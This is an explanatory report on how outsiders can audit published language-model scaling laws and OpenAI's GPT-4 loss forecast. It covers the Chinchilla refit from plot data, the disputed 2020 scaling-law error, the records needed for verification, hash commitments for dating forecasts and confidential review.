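Outsiders can sometimes check a scaling law using data recovered from a published plot. For *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the results of 245 training runs from a plot in the Chinchilla paper, refitted one of its scaling laws and found that the published constants were wrong.

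The law has this form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the irreducible loss. The other four constants determine how fast loss falls as the model and its training text grow.

Besiroglu's group downloaded the paper as a PDF and saved the page in a format that stores each plotted point's position and colour. They used the axis labels to convert each position into a model size and training compute, and read the loss from the colour. Because the colour scale had only 256 shades, they could recover each loss only to within about 0.01. They left five outlying runs out of the main fit, all with unusually high losses and very little training text for the model's size, and checked that including them did not change the conclusion.

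| Constant | Published fit, before rounding | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The refitted law matched the measured loss more closely than the published law for 90 percent of the runs. The constants A and B remain very uncertain, but the differences between the refitted and published values of E and β are far too large to be due to chance.

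Careful readers could have noticed two warning signs without the data. Hoffmann's group estimated the exponent for how fast model size should grow with compute at between 0.454 and 0.455. An interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but the group probably had fewer than 500. The published constants also implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although the group had trained Chinchilla on 20. OpenAI gave no interval for its GPT-4 forecast, so readers can't check that forecast for the first sign.

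The main cause was the averaging error described earlier, which made the fitting program stop too soon. It also stopped too soon each time Hoffmann's group refitted the law to resampled data to estimate the uncertainty. The constants barely moved from their starting values, so the interval looked extremely narrow.

The paper printed β as 0.28, but Besiroglu's group found the value 0.2849 in comments in the paper's source file. This rounding made the problem worse, raising the predicted loss by about 0.04 for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

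Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors, publicly confirmed the averaging mistake. The corrected fit supports the paper's main advice of about 20 tokens per parameter and agrees with the group's two other methods. For runs of 10^26 operations or more, however, it is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

McAleese used the faulty constants more than a year before anyone corrected them. They give his hypothetical GPT-4 a loss 0.13 lower than GPT-3's, compared with only 0.08 lower under the refitted constants. His benchmark forecast would probably have changed too, though he would also have had to recalculate the older models' losses.

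### What the GPT-4 plots could reveal

OpenAI's loss plot should be easier to reconstruct than Chinchilla's because each point's vertical position gives the model's loss, so nobody has to estimate it from colours. The horizontal position gives the model's share of GPT-4's compute. Software can recover these positions almost exactly if the PDF stores the plot as a vector graphic, but pixel size limits the precision if it stores an image. In a hypothetical image where 5 bits of loss spans 1,000 pixels, one pixel is 0.005 bits, or about 0.0035 nats.

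The dotted curve on the plot also contains the constants that OpenAI left out. To recover the floor, a reader can measure the curve's height at three points that are equally far apart on the logarithmic compute axis. The part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same factor at each step, which leads to this formula:

c = (L₁L₃ − L₂²) / (L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂)

On the invented curve from earlier sections, the losses at 10^-8, 10^-4 and 1 are 2.26, 1.50 and 1.20. The formula gives a floor of 1.004, close to the true value of 1.0, and the exponent and the remaining constant are then easy to calculate. On the real plot, measurement errors would matter more if the points were close together.

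A reader could also measure the predicted loss on the curve at GPT-4's compute and subtract GPT-4's plotted loss. This would give the forecast error to within a pixel or two, whereas OpenAI reported only "high accuracy".

Outsiders could test more by refitting a curve to the pilot models' points than by tracing the dotted curve. A refit would show whether the dotted curve is the best fit to those points and how far the forecast moves when one model is left out. It would also allow a backtest, in which a curve fitted to the smaller pilots is used to predict the largest one. Errors in reading the points off the graph would limit these tests. In the invented example, an error in the largest pilot's value more than tripled in the forecast, so an error of 0.0035 nats would become about 0.012.

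If the refitted curve missed GPT-4 by much more than the dotted one, OpenAI would need to explain the difference. It might have given some runs more weight, used runs it did not plot, or adjusted the curve after seeing the result. If the two curves agreed, a crude adjustment would be unlikely, but OpenAI could still have chosen which runs to include.

The programming plot has a simpler curve with no floor, so two points on it are enough to recover α and k. Outsiders could refit the curve with a floor, as Schaeffer's group did for Pythia, and test whether it fits the points better. This would not test the forecasts for the five groups of problems that OpenAI did not plot, including the easiest group, where the forecast was too optimistic.

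### Errors that experts miss

At least one capable team besides Hoffmann's group has published a misleading fit. In July 2026 Diogo Almeida, who worked on optimising language models at OpenAI when it published its 2020 scaling laws, wrote in a blog post that a bug had made those laws wrong. The most detailed summary of his argument is *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, a sensational article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

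According to this summary, Kaplan's group had trained models of every size on about 130 billion tokens, counting repeated text, and lowered the learning rate towards zero over that fixed length. A falling learning rate makes the loss level off near the end of a run. Large models therefore seemed to have stopped benefiting from more text when they had only reached the end of their learning rate schedule. Kaplan's group concluded that most additional compute should go into larger models. The group also wrote that its results were largely independent of the schedule, which made the error harder to find. In Almeida's view, this was true for runs of the fixed length but not for the unlimited text the law was meant to describe.

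This diagnosis is probably wrong, or at least incomplete. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) had already reproduced the 2020 result and then changed parts of the procedure to see what caused it. The paper found that Kaplan's group had left out the compute used by the model's last layer and had given small models too long a warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. It rejected the falling learning rate as the explanation. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), a rebuttal of the Chinese article, identifies the remaining factor as Kaplan's group not tuning the optimiser settings for each model size. It adds that even a constant learning rate reproduces Chinchilla's advice. Li and colleagues note limits of the 2024 study, which fitted its laws to only 16 training runs and estimated some losses by interpolating between checkpoints.

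Almeida admits that he missed the problem while working at OpenAI, and he asks for a corrective note on the original paper. He was an expert with better access than any outsider, but he looked at the learning-rate schedule and assumed that someone had chosen it carefully. Other researchers found the fault in the 2020 advice by training more models under different conditions. Someone checking the GPT-4 forecast should therefore repeat the fit, and preferably some of the training, instead of only reading the files.

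Neither case is evidence that OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast was wrong. The 2020 error was about how to divide compute between model size and training text, and such an error does not necessarily make a forecast of loss wrong. OpenAI says it tested its curve on a much larger model, which would have exposed many fitting errors.

Published research often leaves out information too. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling, of which 45 gave a quantified law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 shared their analysis code and 17 shared their scores or checkpoints. Fifteen did not explain how they counted operations or parameters, even though differences in counting help explain why the 2020 and 2022 laws disagreed. Among the papers that reported how many data points were behind a law, the number ranged from four to several hundred and was usually below 50.

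The survey proposes a four-part checklist. Researchers should state the form of the law and its variables; the number and size of the models, their data and their settings; which checkpoints and test text they used; and how they fitted and validated the curve. OpenAI gave the form of its laws for GPT-4 but little of the rest. The main checklist leaves out when the researchers made a prediction and how many others they made, so it would not settle every question about a forecast.

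### The records that would settle each part

The table lists the evidence needed for the GPT-4 loss forecast.

| Part of the claim | Record that would settle it | Who holds it | Could it be produced today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of the small runs | Training logs or the saved models | OpenAI | Yes, if it kept them or can retrain the models |
| Same recipe for every run | Settings, code versions and data lists | OpenAI | Yes, if it kept them |
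| Date of the forecast | A copy whose date an outsider can confirm | OpenAI, or anyone who received a copy in 2022 | Only if such a copy already exists |
| No later adjustment | The original fit, its inputs and every later version | OpenAI | Partly, because a company can edit its own files |
| All forecasts reported | A list of forecasts, checked against logs of large runs | OpenAI; its computing supplier may have usage logs | Partly, because an unrecorded forecast leaves no trace |
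| GPT-4's final loss | The base model and the original test code | OpenAI | Probably, if it kept the test code |

OpenAI could still repeat the small runs if their logs were lost, because each run took little compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, the largest model behind the loss forecast took about 2 × 10^21 operations to train. A hundred processors, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could do that in about 14 hours. An auditor could pick one of the plotted models at random and ask OpenAI to train it again with the original code and text. A result close to the plotted loss would support both the point on the plot and OpenAI's description of how it produced that point.

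Checking that every run used the same recipe takes more judgement, partly because some methods work better in large models than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which using a mixture of experts has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by 4 in a run of 10^25.

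If that advantage grows by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute, the loss curve is steeper, and this will be visible in the small runs. If most of the advantage appears only beyond the largest small run, the forecast will be too high, by about 0.02 on the invented loss curve. A developer could also add such a method to the large run alone, which would depart from the recipe and might hide a fault elsewhere. The plot would look the same in each case, but an auditor could find the change by comparing the runs' settings.

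Davidson wants AI companies to publish data on how they measure progress in their methods, to help assess whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development without more hardware. Outsiders could use some of the same data to check whether a training recipe behaves consistently from small runs to large ones.

The hardest claim to verify is that OpenAI reported every forecast. An auditor could use the computing supplier's logs to find a large run that OpenAI never mentioned, and ask OpenAI's staff what they had expected from it. But the auditor would find no record of a forecast that someone wrote on a whiteboard and erased when it failed.

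### Fixing the date of a secret forecast

A developer can use a cryptographic hash to prove when it made a forecast without revealing the forecast. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or find another file that matches it.

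The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer writes down the predicted loss, the test text, the tokenizer, the unit, the run that the forecast applies to and the size of error that would count as a failure.
2. It adds a long string of random characters to the file.
3. It calculates the hash of the whole file.
4. Before the large run begins, it publishes the hash somewhere that it can't later alter, such as a newspaper or several independent archives.
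5. When the run is over, it shows the file to the public or to an auditor, who calculates the hash again and compares it with the published one.

The random characters stop rivals from guessing the forecast. A loss given to three decimal places has only about 10,000 possible values between 0 and 10. If everything else in the file were predictable, a rival could calculate the hash for each value in well under a second and see which one matched the published hash.

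OpenAI can no longer prove when it made its GPT-4 forecast by publishing a hash of the file. A hash published in December 2026 would prove only that the file existed by then, more than four years after GPT-4 finished training. A date inside the file wouldn't help, because anyone can create a file today that contains a perfect forecast and the words "written in 2022". If OpenAI had sent the forecast or its hash to someone outside the company at the time, that person could confirm when they received it.

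A developer could still cheat by publishing hashes of several different forecasts and later revealing only the one that matched the result. For example, it could hash twenty files containing forecasts from 1.10 to 1.29 in steps of 0.01. To prevent this, the developer would have to number its forecasts in one public list and agree to reveal them all, with any unrevealed forecast counted as a failure.

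A hash also doesn't show how the developer made the forecast. Publishing the hash before the large run starts rules out the use of partial results from that run, which is a good reason not to wait until "shortly after" the start to make the forecast, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

Posting the forecast itself, as Marin does, is simpler than posting a hash of it and lets readers discuss the forecast during the run. Hashing is useful mainly for companies that don't want rivals to know how good their next model will be.

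### Review under confidentiality

If a company wants to keep its forecast secret even after the run, an outside reviewer could examine it under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusions. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a partial precedent, though it concerned how far AI had accelerated the company's research, not scaling forecasts. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers had to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

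A scaling forecast should be easier to review because the result is a few numbers. The reviewer should start with the complete job log from OpenAI's training computers, not a folder prepared by the forecasting team. Comparing the log with the plot would reveal any missing runs, and the company could explain why it left them out. The reviewer could then measure the large model's loss again and repeat the fit with different software, which might have caught the Chinchilla error.

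The published conclusion could be as short as this invented example: the developer used 12 small runs and left out three for stated reasons, its forecast was 0.4 percent too high, and one of its two other forecasts failed. Outsiders would learn far more from this than from a claim of "high accuracy", and it would not reveal the model's size, training text or total compute.

The terms of a reviewer's agreement with the developer matter as much as the reviewer's access to its records. If the developer can block an unfavourable report, a published success is weak evidence, like any forecast that a developer announces only when it works. The developer should be able to remove trade secrets from the report but not change its conclusion. It should also announce the review in advance, so that people notice if no report appears.

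OpenAI cites competition and safety as its reasons for secrecy. These reasons are strongest for the training text, code and settings, which could help a rival copy the model, but a confidential reviewer can inspect them without publishing them. The reasons are much weaker for the constants of the loss curve, because anyone can already estimate them by tracing the dotted line in the published plot. A table of each small run's loss and its share of GPT-4's compute would add little to what a careful reader can measure from the plot, unless OpenAI left some runs off it.
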